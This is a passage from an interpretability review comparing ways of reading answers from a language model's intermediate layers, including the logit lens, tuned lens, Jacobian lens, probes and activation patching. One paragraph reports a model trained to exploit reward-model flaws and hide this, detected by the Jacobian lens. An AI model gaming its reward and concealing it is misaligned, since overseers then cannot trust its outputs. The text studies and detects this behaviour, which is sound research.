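| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 27.4 | 22 |
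| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 27.3 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 46.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 29.4 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 26.3 | 24 |

Gao reports that knowledge emerges beyond 80% of the depth in every model. That holds for the reported means, but those means include the missing answers. In Pythia, which seems to be the most extreme case of late emergence, the few answers that appeared before the last layer appeared, on average, less than halfway through. In Llama and Mistral, such answers appeared on average about three quarters of the way through.

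Gao suggests that Mistral's form of attention, which limits how far back each token can attend, lets information reach the answer position earlier. But Gao notes that this is only a correlation, and the models differ in many other ways. The "final / never" share was 85.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and 37.3% in a version tuned to follow instructions. Either answers formed earlier in the tuned version or fewer were missing from its output, and this measure can't distinguish the two.

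Changing the threshold doesn't settle whether an answer is absent or forms late. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, the share of right answers that stayed outside the top $k$ at every layer before the last ranged from 100% for $k=1$ to 64.7% for $k=100$. The rank of those answers at the last layer is still unknown.

The tuned lens gave almost the same total, 85.7%, so a trained correction for each layer is unlikely to reveal most of the missing answers. But the results for individual answers match much less closely. About 115 answers appeared before the last layer under each lens, and the emergence layer was the same for 74.9% of all questions. These figures imply that only 14 to 27 answers appeared early under both lenses, when about 16 would be expected to overlap by chance. The early answers appeared at about layer 23 on average under the logit lens and about layer 8 under the tuned lens. Some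 of those layer-8 appearances may be common words that the tuned lens tends to rank highly in early layers.

The tuned lens also cannot show that the other answers formed late. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it is unlikely to rank an answer highly if the output does not. Both lenses could also miss an answer that is present.

As a control, Gao asked the models to classify the sentiment of short texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 0.5% of the correct labels fell into the "final / never" group, compared with 84.9% of factual answers in a matched sample. The logit lens can therefore read at least some answers from this model's intermediate layers. The result may not support Gao's broader conclusion that late emergence is specific to factual recall, because a sentiment question has only a few possible labels, and all of them may enter the top ten before the model has chosen one. Gupta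 and colleagues saw this in Pythia-6.9B when the prompt included four solved examples. Both labels reached the top ranks in the first half of the model, and "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

In the control, Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B could not classify sentiment without examples in the prompt, and 100% of their answers fell into the "final / never" group. Gao excludes both models from the comparison and says their figures don't reflect information that emerges late. This is reasonable, but a "final / never" result on a TruthfulQA question could also mean that Qwen2.5-7B can't answer it.

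Gao also removed the last normalization and found the same 85.9%. Gao takes this as strong evidence that late emergence is a property of the residual stream, but the normalization's division has no effect on ranks, so removing it could not have changed the result. Removing the learned gains could have changed it, but the identical figures suggest that Gao left them in place. Multiplying the normalization's output by 1.5 raised the share to 95.7%. Uniform scaling should not change ranks either, so something else must have changed in that test.

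### Gradual averages from sudden jumps

Averages over prompts are a poor guide to whether answers emerge abruptly. Suppose that in each of ten prompts the answer's probability jumps from 0% to 100% in a single layer, at layer 11 in the first prompt, layer 12 in the second, and so on up to layer 20. The average probability then rises by 10 points per layer and looks like a steady accumulation of evidence, although no individual run behaves that way. Plotting the runs separately avoids this problem, as does aligning the curves at their jumps before averaging them, although alignment can make noisy curves look more sudden than they are.

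Balogh's accuracy curve for GPT-2 Small looks gradual in this way. Over the last five layers, the logit lens's top prediction was correct 17.0%, 22.7%, 29.5%, 34.4% and 39.0% of the time. Individual answers appeared at very different depths. "Lincoln" ranked first after "Abraham" from the first layer, whereas "moon" overtook "planet" only in the second-to-last layer. In a prompt about the speed of light, "second" ranked first only at the last layer.

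But the layers at which these answers appear don't show whether the change within each run was sudden. Like probability, a top-rank measure can jump while the logit difference climbs steadily.

When answers jump in rank at the same layer, their average rank jumps there too. *The Hard Decision Layer* finds the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice, among four options, improves most. On 100 commonsense questions, Qwen3-4B's average went from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25, and accuracy rose from 26% to 87%. An average of 1.01 means the final choice already ranked first on nearly every question. Llama-3.1-8B's average improved most at layer 18 of 32, but only to 1.52, and accuracy later rose from 63% to 80%, so some of its choices evidently changed after that layer. Because the study tracks whichever option the model finally chooses, that option always ranks first at the end, and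 no answer can be missing.

### What DoLa implies about late emergence

DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues developed to make models more accurate, contrasts early and late layers. At each step, it finds the earlier layer whose logit-lens prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores each token by how much its probability has grown since that layer:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{final}}(x)}{p_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

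For example, suppose "London" rises from 20% to 35% and "Paris" from 1% to 30%. The model alone would output "London", but DoLa would output "Paris", because its probability grew 30-fold. A cutoff excludes tokens whose final probability is too low. DoLa should help if right answers gain more than wrong ones in the later layers.

In Gao's tests, DoLa raised Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 22% to 28%, which Gao attributes to late emergence. The gains were smaller for Mistral-7B (20.4% to 22.8%) and Llama-3.1-8B (19.0% to 19.3%), where steering vectors worked better. Gao proposes that DoLa is the better choice when more than about 80% of answers fall into the "final / never" group. But this rule is based on three models, and DoLa's advantage over steering in Qwen was not statistically significant ($p=0.069$). DoLa also did worse relative to steering in Llama than in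 Mistral, although Llama had a much larger "final / never" share. Within Qwen, DoLa nearly always selected one of the first two layers as its early layer, and the selected layer had almost no correlation with the layer at which the answer emerged.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa more broadly, on ten models, and found little benefit. It reported the best settings for each model. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy stayed the same in five models and fell in three, including from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B.

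Their prompts included six solved examples, and their baseline scores were often much higher than Gao's. Mistral 7B, for instance, scored 32% without DoLa, compared with 20% in Gao's tests. If the examples also bring more right answers into the output's top ten, some of the answers Gao counted as late may have been missing only because of the prompt.

Da Silva and colleagues also traced the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. Contrasting with an early layer therefore raises the scores of both kinds of answer, which may explain why DoLa so often fails. Since right and wrong answers may both emerge late, a failure of DoLa is not evidence against late emergence. A success is not good evidence for it, because DoLa needs only a difference in growth between the two layers it compares, and the growth could have happened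 anywhere between them.

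## Readouts that translate intermediate states: tuned lens, Jacobian lens and probes

The logit lens misses an answer that a middle layer encodes in coordinates the unembedding doesn't read. Other readouts try to correct for this by translating the state before decoding it. They can recover missed answers, but the translation can also supply an answer that the state doesn't contain. How strongly a blank reading suggests that the answer is absent therefore depends on how the translation is derived.

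### Why a state may need translating

Model A, from the earlier two-coordinate example, has the state (0,3) before its last layer and (3,3) after it. The unembedding reads only the first coordinate, so the logit lens gives 0 before the last layer. Suppose that the last layer always adds the second coordinate to the first. A readout could do the same by multiplying the state by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

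The reading is now 3 whether the second coordinate encoded a finished "Paris" or only the identity of the tower. If it encoded only the tower's identity, the matrix has computed the step from the tower to "Paris" that the model computes in its last layer.

In real models, the coordinates drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of Pythia-12B's hidden states across layers. Layer 4 introduced two coordinates with such large variance that they dominated the comparison. Without those two, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with the distance between them. In the models they studied, the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token.

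### The tuned lens

In 2021, nostalgebraist tried to rescue the logit lens for GPT-Neo by passing each intermediate state through the model's last layer before decoding it. This worked only partly. Belrose and colleagues then introduced the tuned lens in 2023, which corrects each layer's state with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

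An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant. The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. The constant stands in for what later layers add on average. It addresses the bias that Belrose and colleagues had measured in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens until the very end of the network.

To train the lens, they keep the model's own weights fixed and start each $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. They run the model on ordinary text and compare two predictions at every position: the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q$. The loss is the KL divergence,

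$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. For example, if the model gives "Paris" 80% and "Rome" 20% while the lens gives each 50%, the loss is about 0.19 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to lower the average loss over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

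The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, whether or not that output is true. If the model places the Eiffel Tower in London, training pushes the lens towards "London". Belrose and colleagues argue that training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't learned. This keeps the lens from learning correct answers that the model hasn't learned, but the lens can still predict an answer before the model has computed it, because the loss at layer 10 rewards predicting the final output even if layer 10 hasn't computed it.

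On 16.4 million tokens, the tuned lens predicted the next token more accurately than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its bias was much lower. Belrose and colleagues also found the directions that most influenced the tuned lens. Removing them from the model's states tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens relies at least partly on features that the model uses.

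*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports less favourable results for the tuned lens in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix barely changed the directions it assigned to words. When the researchers removed the constant that the lens adds, its readings became nearly identical to the logit lens's. That constant is the same for every prompt, so the tuned lens's advantage in these layers reflected almost no information about the particular prompt.

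A constant that favours common words could partly explain why Gupta and colleagues saw so many of them in early layers, and why the early answers in Gao's study appeared sooner under the tuned lens than under the logit lens. This explanation is only plausible, because the evidence about the constant comes from a different model.

In later layers, the tuned lens tends to show the model's upcoming output instead of intermediate results. In one test, the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the logit lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The tuned lens mostly showed predictions of the next piece of text, with "nine" only at lower ranks. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, so its training does little to make it show a result that the model isn't about to write.

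When the model does write the answer, the same tendency makes the tuned lens show it early. On a question that required two facts, the tuned lens showed the final answer from 38% of the way through the model, before the other lenses had moved past the intermediate fact. An early "Paris" under the tuned lens may therefore mean that the state contains "Paris", or only that it contains enough information for the lens to predict it.

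### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from the same study of Claude. It obtains its matrix from the effects of the model's later layers, with no training to match the output. Suppose a researcher changes one coordinate of a state very slightly and measures how each coordinate of the final state changes. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The J-lens averages it over many contexts:

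$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the changed state, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. A state therefore gets credit for words it would make more likely further on, as well as for the next token. The default corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text like the model's training data. The readout is then

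$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the logit lens followed by a softmax. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant term that could push every prompt toward the same guess. It also needs little data, since averages over only ten sequences did better than both other lenses in the study's tests.

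For Model A, the Jacobian of the last layer is the matrix given earlier, so the J-lens reads 3 where the logit lens reads 0. If the last layer copied the second coordinate in only half of all contexts, the top-right entry would average 0.5 and the reading would be 1.5. The J-lens measures a state's average effect on the output, which can differ from its effect in the prompt under study.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the words that rank highly as ones the model is "poised to verbalize", though it need not be about to say them. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. They added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to the states of the user's message. The model named lightning only when its reply reached the point of reporting what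 it detected. Across 100 concepts, it named the added one in most trials.

The J-lens can also show content that the logit lens misses. Researchers had trained one model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and to hide this. The J-lens's top 25 tokens at the start of this model's replies often included "reward" or "bias", even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions, and the J-lens showed neither in a comparison model without this training. The researchers knew which words to look for, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the J-lens produces these words regardless of how a model was trained.

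To compare the three lenses more broadly, the researchers assembled six kinds of prompt, each requiring a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two kinds and substantial for four. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing for the two kinds where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

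The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth and the J-lens was the worst, behind the logit lens through most of the model. The J-lens is therefore useful for finding words that the model represents without outputting them, but it is a poor guide to when the model's output is settled.

J-lens readings are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. The study leaves open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the average over the intervening layers is too crude to read them. A blank reading at an early layer is therefore very weak evidence of absence.

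Another limit is that each direction belongs to a single token. "Prompt injection", meaning instructions hidden in text that a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. A concept with no one-token name may not appear at all. Even when every relevant word appears, the list doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be part of a correct fact about spiders or just three associated words.

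Finally, a model can use information without representing its name. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied one ("unacceptable"), but "adjective" never entered the J-lens's top ten. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model evidently had the grammatical information in both runs, even though "adjective" was absent from the first run's top ten.

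### Words that the J-lens misses

Averaging over contexts creates a more specific blind spot. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested the J-lens on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model, by trying to read each word at its own token. This is a useful test because the state there must carry information about the word the model has just received.

The J-lens ranked country names first or second at their own tokens from layer 1 onwards. In prompts that asked for an antonym or a French translation, it ranked the words only about 200th on average at layer 4. At the token "comfortable", it showed formatting tags through layer 12, and the word first entered its top five at layer 23.

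To check that these states still mattered, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the whole state at the word with the corresponding state from a prompt about another word. The model then gave the new word's antonym in 80% of cases and its translation in 88%. When they exchanged only the J-lens directions of the two words, the success rates were 0% and 1%, although the same exchange worked in 73% of cases for countries and their capitals. The copied state contains everything the model had computed at that token, so it isn't clear exactly which features changed the answer. But the state did hold usable information about the word that the J-lens missed.

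Zahedi and colleagues attribute the failure to words with many meanings. Words with more senses in WordNet, a lexical database, tended to rank worse at layer 4, with correlations of 0.45 for the antonym task and 0.71 for translation. WordNet lists 24 senses for "flat" and one for "decorative". A name affects later predictions fairly consistently, but a word with many senses does so only after the context has selected one sense, which happened at around layer 16 in this model.

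Averaging can hide such a word. Suppose Model A's last layer adds the second coordinate to the first in half of all contexts and subtracts it in the other half. The top-right entry of the average Jacobian is then zero, so the J-lens gives 0 for the state (0,3), even though the second coordinate affects the output in every context.

This explanation fits the results, but the correlations alone don't establish it. Words with many senses also tend to be common, and frequency might have its own effect. The J-lens for this model came from averages over Wikipedia text, and a different corpus might produce different gaps. The blind spot is less of a concern for a missing "Paris", since the lens did well on names in the test. It matters more for an answer such as "flat", or for a missing intermediate step that the model would express with an everyday word.

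### Probes and control tasks

A probe doesn't need a token for what it detects, because researchers choose its label, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label computes

$$P(y=1\mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w\cdot h_\ell + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. Training chooses the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. The researchers then measure accuracy on examples that the probe didn't see during training, and usually repeat the process at every layer.

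A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can detect patterns that no single direction captures. For example, suppose two coordinates are each either 1 or −1, and the right answer is "yes" when they match. Any linear probe gets at least one of the four combinations wrong, but a small network can learn the rule. However, the network may be making a comparison that the model makes only in a later layer. In that case, the state contained the two coordinates but not the answer, which the probe computed itself. A linear probe can do this too when the answer is a weighted sum of values in the state, as with the matrix for Model A.

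Probes can also memorize. A probe trained to name a landmark's country from the state at the landmark could learn that the Eiffel Tower goes with France, even if the state encodes only which landmark it is. Testing the probe on landmarks left out of training helps detect this. Another check is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers assign each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so success means that the probe has memorized which word has which label.

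Suppose a nonlinear probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 92% and 60%. The linear probe's result is better evidence about the model, despite its lower score on the real task. But a control task doesn't rule out that a probe computes the answer itself by applying a general rule to information in the intermediate state, because the control task's arbitrary labels have no such rule to learn.

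Even linear probes can recover a lot of information that the model doesn't need for its answer. *What do your logits know?* showed images to three vision-language models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes on the models' states recovered almost every property tested with near-perfect accuracy, including the sphere's material and the colours of other objects. The exception was the object's position in the image.

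Much of this information remained in the tuned lens's scores for just "Yes" and "No" across the layers. The probes could partly recover the sphere's size or material from those scores, even though the two words don't name these properties. A heatmap with "Yes" in every cell can therefore come from states that contain many other facts about the image.

### Asking the model to decode its own state

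With Patchscopes, researchers insert a state into another prompt and let the model decode it. For example, in the prompt "dog → dog; chair → chair; x →", they replace the state at "x" with the one under study. If the model continues with "Eiffel Tower", the inserted state must carry information about the tower. Patchscopes has an advantage over the lenses because the answer can run to several tokens.

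But the later layers continue to compute after the insertion. If the prompt instead reads "The city where x stands is", a continuation of "Paris" shows that the model can derive the city from the state, but the state may have held only the tower's identity. Lincroft and colleagues' test, in which a state from "Tower" changed "Rome" to "Paris", has the same ambiguity. A prompt that only requires repetition leaves less to compute but can't remove the problem.

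*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds that methods that produce free text can confabulate, describing something the state doesn't contain. One check is to insert a state from an unrelated prompt, or a random vector of the same size. If the model still names famous landmarks, its answers come partly from the decoding prompt.

### When the lens reads nothing and probes succeed

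Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, report an especially large gap between a lens and probes. They used 500 film clips to test eight open-source models that take video, sound and text. Some questions contained a false detail. For example, one question mentioned a man in a blue shirt when his shirt was maroon, and then asked the colour of a woman's dress. The model could choose one of four colours or say that the visual or audio detail was wrong.

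Most of the models accepted nearly all of the false details. To find out whether the models had detected the mismatch, Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish misleading questions from standard ones from the last token's state. They also used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer letter. In three models, this probability was close to zero at every layer. The table gives their results for visual questions, with the highest lens probability from any layer.

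| Model | Standard questions answered correctly | False details rejected | Lens, standard | Lens, misleading | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 6.6% | 0.005 | 0.001 | 84.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6% | 9.0% | 0.035 | 0.000 | 83.2% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0% | 13.8% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 99.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the mismatch signal lies in a part of the state that the unembedding doesn't read. However, the probe predicted whether the question was misleading, while the lens was used to look for the letter of the correct option. A model could detect that something was wrong with the shirt without selecting the corresponding letter. In that case the letter would be absent, and the lens would correctly not show it.

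OmniVinci answered three quarters of the standard questions correctly, yet the lens gave the correct letter a probability of at most 0.005. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own output, so poor translation can't explain a near-zero reading there. The model may have started its reply with another token, such as a space, before writing the letter. If so, the letter was the wrong token to track at that position, and the near-zero values are weak evidence about the coordinates of earlier layers. Comparing only the six option letters would help settle this.

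The probe scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Each probe's data had twice as many standard questions as misleading ones, so always guessing "standard" would be right 67% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 73.4%, because the false details left traces in the wording. Nguyen and colleagues removed from the states the features that predicted the question's text, then retrained the probes. The probes on OmniVinci and MiniCPM-o still reached about 79%. This suggests that these models' states contain some information from comparing the question with the video, but far less than a score of 84% might imply.

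Baichuan's 99.3% is harder to interpret because it came from layer 2, where the model has had little opportunity to compare a film clip with a question. The result may reflect some other difference between the two sets of questions. Nguyen and colleagues describe this signal as near its ceiling and leave Baichuan out of their comparison of vision and sound.

They also tested whether the information was useful. A small neural-network probe estimated how likely each question was to be misleading, and an added rule used that estimate to raise the scores of the two rejection options. Average accuracy across the eight models rose by 15 percentage points, with standard and misleading questions weighted equally. In most models, accuracy on standard questions fell as rejections became more common. When the researchers limited that loss to 3 points, the overall gain was 9.9 points.

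This shows that an outside system can use the probe's estimate, but not that the model's own later layers could, because the added rule bypassed them. A probe that had learned only the wording of misleading questions might also have produced some of the gain.

### Two opposite errors

A readout can be too weak to find an answer that is present, as the J-lens was with "comfortable". It can also be strong enough to produce an answer the model hasn't computed, as when a nonlinear probe does a comparison itself or the tuned lens anticipates the output. Making a readout more powerful reduces the first error but increases the second, so a negative result becomes more informative and a positive result less so.

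Each negative result excludes something fairly specific about the state at the layer and position tested:

| Readout | What a negative result excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The answer's token ranks highly when the unembedding decodes the state directly | The answer is in other coordinates |
| Tuned lens | The answer ranks highly after the affine map that best predicts the output on ordinary text | The answer is present but the model won't say it next, or its form is too rare for the map to learn |
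| J-lens | The state pushes the model towards the answer's token, averaged over many contexts | The effect depends on context, or the answer has no one-token name |
| Linear probe | A direction that the training examples reveal predicts the chosen label | The form is nonlinear, or the examples were too few |
| Nonlinear probe | This kind of network can learn the label from these examples | A different network or more examples would succeed |
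| Patchscopes | The model expresses the answer after this insertion into this prompt | Another prompt or insertion layer would work |

None of these results covers other positions.

Researchers can check whether a readout is weak by applying it where they know the answer is present. If a lens can't find "Paris" at the token "Paris" in layer 10, its failure to find "Paris" at the answer position in the same layer is weak evidence that the answer is absent there. A lens that passes this test could still miss the answer, since the model may represent a word it has just read differently from an answer it is about to give.

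Researchers can check for an overactive readout by applying it to a state that can't contain the answer. They could block attention from every later token to "Eiffel Tower" until layer 10, then read the answer position at that layer. That state would have received no information about the tower, so a high rank for "Paris" would have to come from the rest of the prompt or from the readout itself. More simply, they could read the same layer after "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" ranks just as highly there, the readout is probably producing a famous city regardless of the landmark.

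Negative results from several methods are weaker evidence than they seem if the methods share a limitation. The logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens all use the same unembedding and score only single tokens. If the model represents its answer as a description with no one-token name, all three can miss it, so their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is absent. A probe trained to detect that description, with a control task, would be a more independent test.

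## Activation patching: testing which layer carries the answer

A lens or a probe decodes a state without running the layers that follow it. In activation patching, researchers copy a state from one run into another, let the later layers run, and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the copied state contained either the new answer itself or information that the later layers could use to compute it. Much of the difficulty in interpreting patching is distinguishing between these two cases.

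### Three runs and a recovery score

Activation patching needs two prompts with different answers. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the target prompt. Researchers save the model's states during the source run and record the normal output, "Rome", during the target run. In the patched run, they repeat the target prompt but replace the state at one layer and position with the corresponding saved state. Many papers call the source prompt clean and the target prompt corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend making the target prompt by swapping the key words for related ones with the same number of tokens, which keeps the positions aligned.

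Let $m$ be the final logit of "Paris" minus the final logit of "Rome". The usual score for a patch at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$R(\ell,t)=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}(\ell,t)-m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}}-m_{\text{target}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means the patched run favours "Paris" as strongly as the source run does. For example, if the difference is 6 in the source run, −4 in the target run and 1 in the patched run, the patch raises the difference by 5 of the 10 points between the target and source runs, so the recovery is 0.5. The score can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

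Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and position and plot the scores as a heatmap with the same axes as a lens heatmap. With 28 layers and 10 tokens, this takes 280 patched runs for each pair of prompts. One pair can be unrepresentative, so *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of transformers that predict a property of elliptic curves, averages the scores over 200 pairs.

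Some scores can be predicted, which helps catch mistakes in the code. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the state at the answer position, so copying that state must give a recovery of 1, and copying the state at any other position must give 0. A patched run that replaces nothing should also match the ordinary run exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* includes this check in its tests of prompts that forbid a word.

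### Patching models A and B

Patching can distinguish the two toy models from earlier, which both give a lens reading of 0 before the last layer and 3 after it. Here the reading is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and we suppose that every value of 3 becomes −3 when the prompt is about the Colosseum. Model A's last layer adds the second coordinate to the first, while Model B's last layer copies the answer from another token.

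| Model | Source state before the last layer | Target state before the last layer | State after the last layer in the patched run | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,3) | (0,−3) | (3,3) | 1 |
| B | (0,0) | (0,0) | (−3,0) | 0 |

In A, the patch replaces (0,−3) with (0,3), which the last layer turns into a reading of 3, so the answer flips to "Paris". In B, the patch replaces (0,0) with an identical state, so the last layer's attention still copies "Rome" from the other token. To flip B's answer, researchers have to patch that other token.

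The patch therefore shows that A's answer position already held the deciding information and B's did not. It doesn't show whether A's second coordinate holds a finished "Paris" or only the identity of the Eiffel Tower, because the last layer runs after the patch in either case.

### The ingredients trap

Suppose a researcher patches the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. This is equivalent to typing "Eiffel Tower" into the target prompt, so the model answers "Paris" and the recovery is 1. But no layer has run at that point, so "Paris" can't have formed yet. The later layers compute it from the new landmark.

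The same thing can happen in higher layers. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it five examples of countries and their capitals, followed by another country. When they replaced the state at that last country's name with the state from a prompt about a different country, the model gave the different country's capital in 99% of cases. If the different country was Japan, for example, the copied state needed to carry only "Japan" for the later layers to produce "Tokyo".

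A patched state also carries the results of all the earlier layers in the source run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises "Prize" when both words are present there. If the target prompt consists of random words, patching in the neuron's output is enough to restore "Prize", but patching in only the head's output is not, although the model needs both. Patching the neuron works because it had already received both words in the source run.

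A high recovery at layer 20 therefore shows that the state by then held enough information for the remaining layers to produce the answer, not that layer 20 computed it. To isolate what one layer contributes, researchers can patch only what its attention or MLP adds to the residual stream, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* does for attention.

### Sources that share an answer

Patching from several source prompts that reach the same answer from different inputs can distinguish a state that holds the answer from one that holds only an input. Suppose the target prompt is 6+2 and the sources are 3+4 and 2+5, which both give 7. If the copied state holds only the first number, the later layers add it to the target's 2, and the model outputs 5 for the first source and 4 for the second. If the state holds the sum, the model outputs 7 for both.

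Agreement between the sources doesn't prove that the patched state contains the answer, because a state that holds both numbers would also lead to 7 if the later layers added them. Averaging the states from many problems with the same answer reduces this ambiguity. Suppose a state encodes two factors as simple quantities. Averaging the states for 2×12 and 12×2 gives factors of 7 and 7, whose product is 49, but if the states already encoded the answer, their average would still be 24. Sums are a bad choice for this test, because the averages of 3+4 and 2+5 are 2.5 and 4.5, which still add up to 7.

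Facts need more care than arithmetic. The Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and Notre-Dame are all in France as well as Paris, so the average state from prompts about them might carry "France" and let the later layers derive "Paris". A better average combines prompts that lead to "Paris" through unrelated facts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in". A useful control keeps the landmark but changes the question. If the answer-position state from "The Eiffel Tower is made of" also changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris", it must have carried the tower's identity, since the answer to that prompt isn't a city.

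### Multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B

A test by Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, applies this averaging to multiplication. The test came up in an online discussion of natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced in May 2026. Such an autoencoder is a pair of language models trained together, one to describe a state in words and the other to reconstruct the state from the description.

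The discussion began when someone used an autoencoder to study how Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, multiplies. At layer 20, the autoencoder's descriptions often contained a different multiplication problem, and in 90.5% of cases that problem's stated answer had the right digit in the right place. Shuffling the answers reduced this to 15%. At the same layer, the logit lens gave the right digit a very low probability. These results left it unclear whether the model had computed the digit by layer 20 or the autoencoder, which is itself built from a language model, had done some of the arithmetic.

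Batson collected the states at the equals sign and the digits of the answer in statements such as "For example 7x24=168". He then patched them into other problems in three ways. In the simplest, he copied the states from one problem with the desired answer. In the second, he averaged the states over all problems with exactly that answer, and in the third, over all problems with a given digit in a given place, such as a 6 in the middle.

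At layer 20, the patched-in answer was very unlikely to appear in the output. Its probability rose over layers 22–24, at a rate that depended on the factor, the digit and the kind of patch, and had levelled off in every case by layer 24. The logit-lens reading had barely begun to change by then.

Patching at layer 20 had little effect, so the states at these positions did not yet determine the answer. The patch did not change the target problem's factors, so later layers could still use them to compute the original product. Layer 20 may have held a tentative answer that later layers overwrote, but if so, it had little influence on the output.

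By layer 24, the states determined the answer, and the averages make it unlikely that they did so only by carrying particular factors. The average over a single digit is stronger evidence of this than the average over one exact product, because it mixes far more factor pairs. In this model, the lens reading therefore seems to have been blank before about layer 22 because the answer had not yet formed at these positions, and at layer 24 because the lens did not show an answer that was already there. This was an informal test of one model on one kind of problem, so the exact layers may differ for other models or problems.

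By contrast, a linear probe's confidence in the digit was about as high at layer 5 as at layer 20, although Batson thinks it very unlikely that the model had done any real arithmetic by layer 5. He suspects that attention had already spread information about the factors to these positions, and that the probe used it. That information can make a probe surprisingly accurate, since an even factor, for example, rules out every odd last digit. In a follow-up test at layer 20, a probe's top prediction was right 50.8% of the time, and the right digit was among its top three predictions in 90% of cases.

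Yan, in *Addition in Four Movements*, found a similar gap between probes and the lens for multi-digit addition in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes could decode the digits of the result almost perfectly in deeper layers, but the lens reliably ranked the right token first only near the output. Given the multiplication results, the probe result alone is weak evidence that the sum had formed before the lens showed it. Patching averaged states into new sums would not settle whether it had, for the reason given above, unless the problems also varied in ways that averaging can't preserve, such as which digits carry over.

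### The handoff

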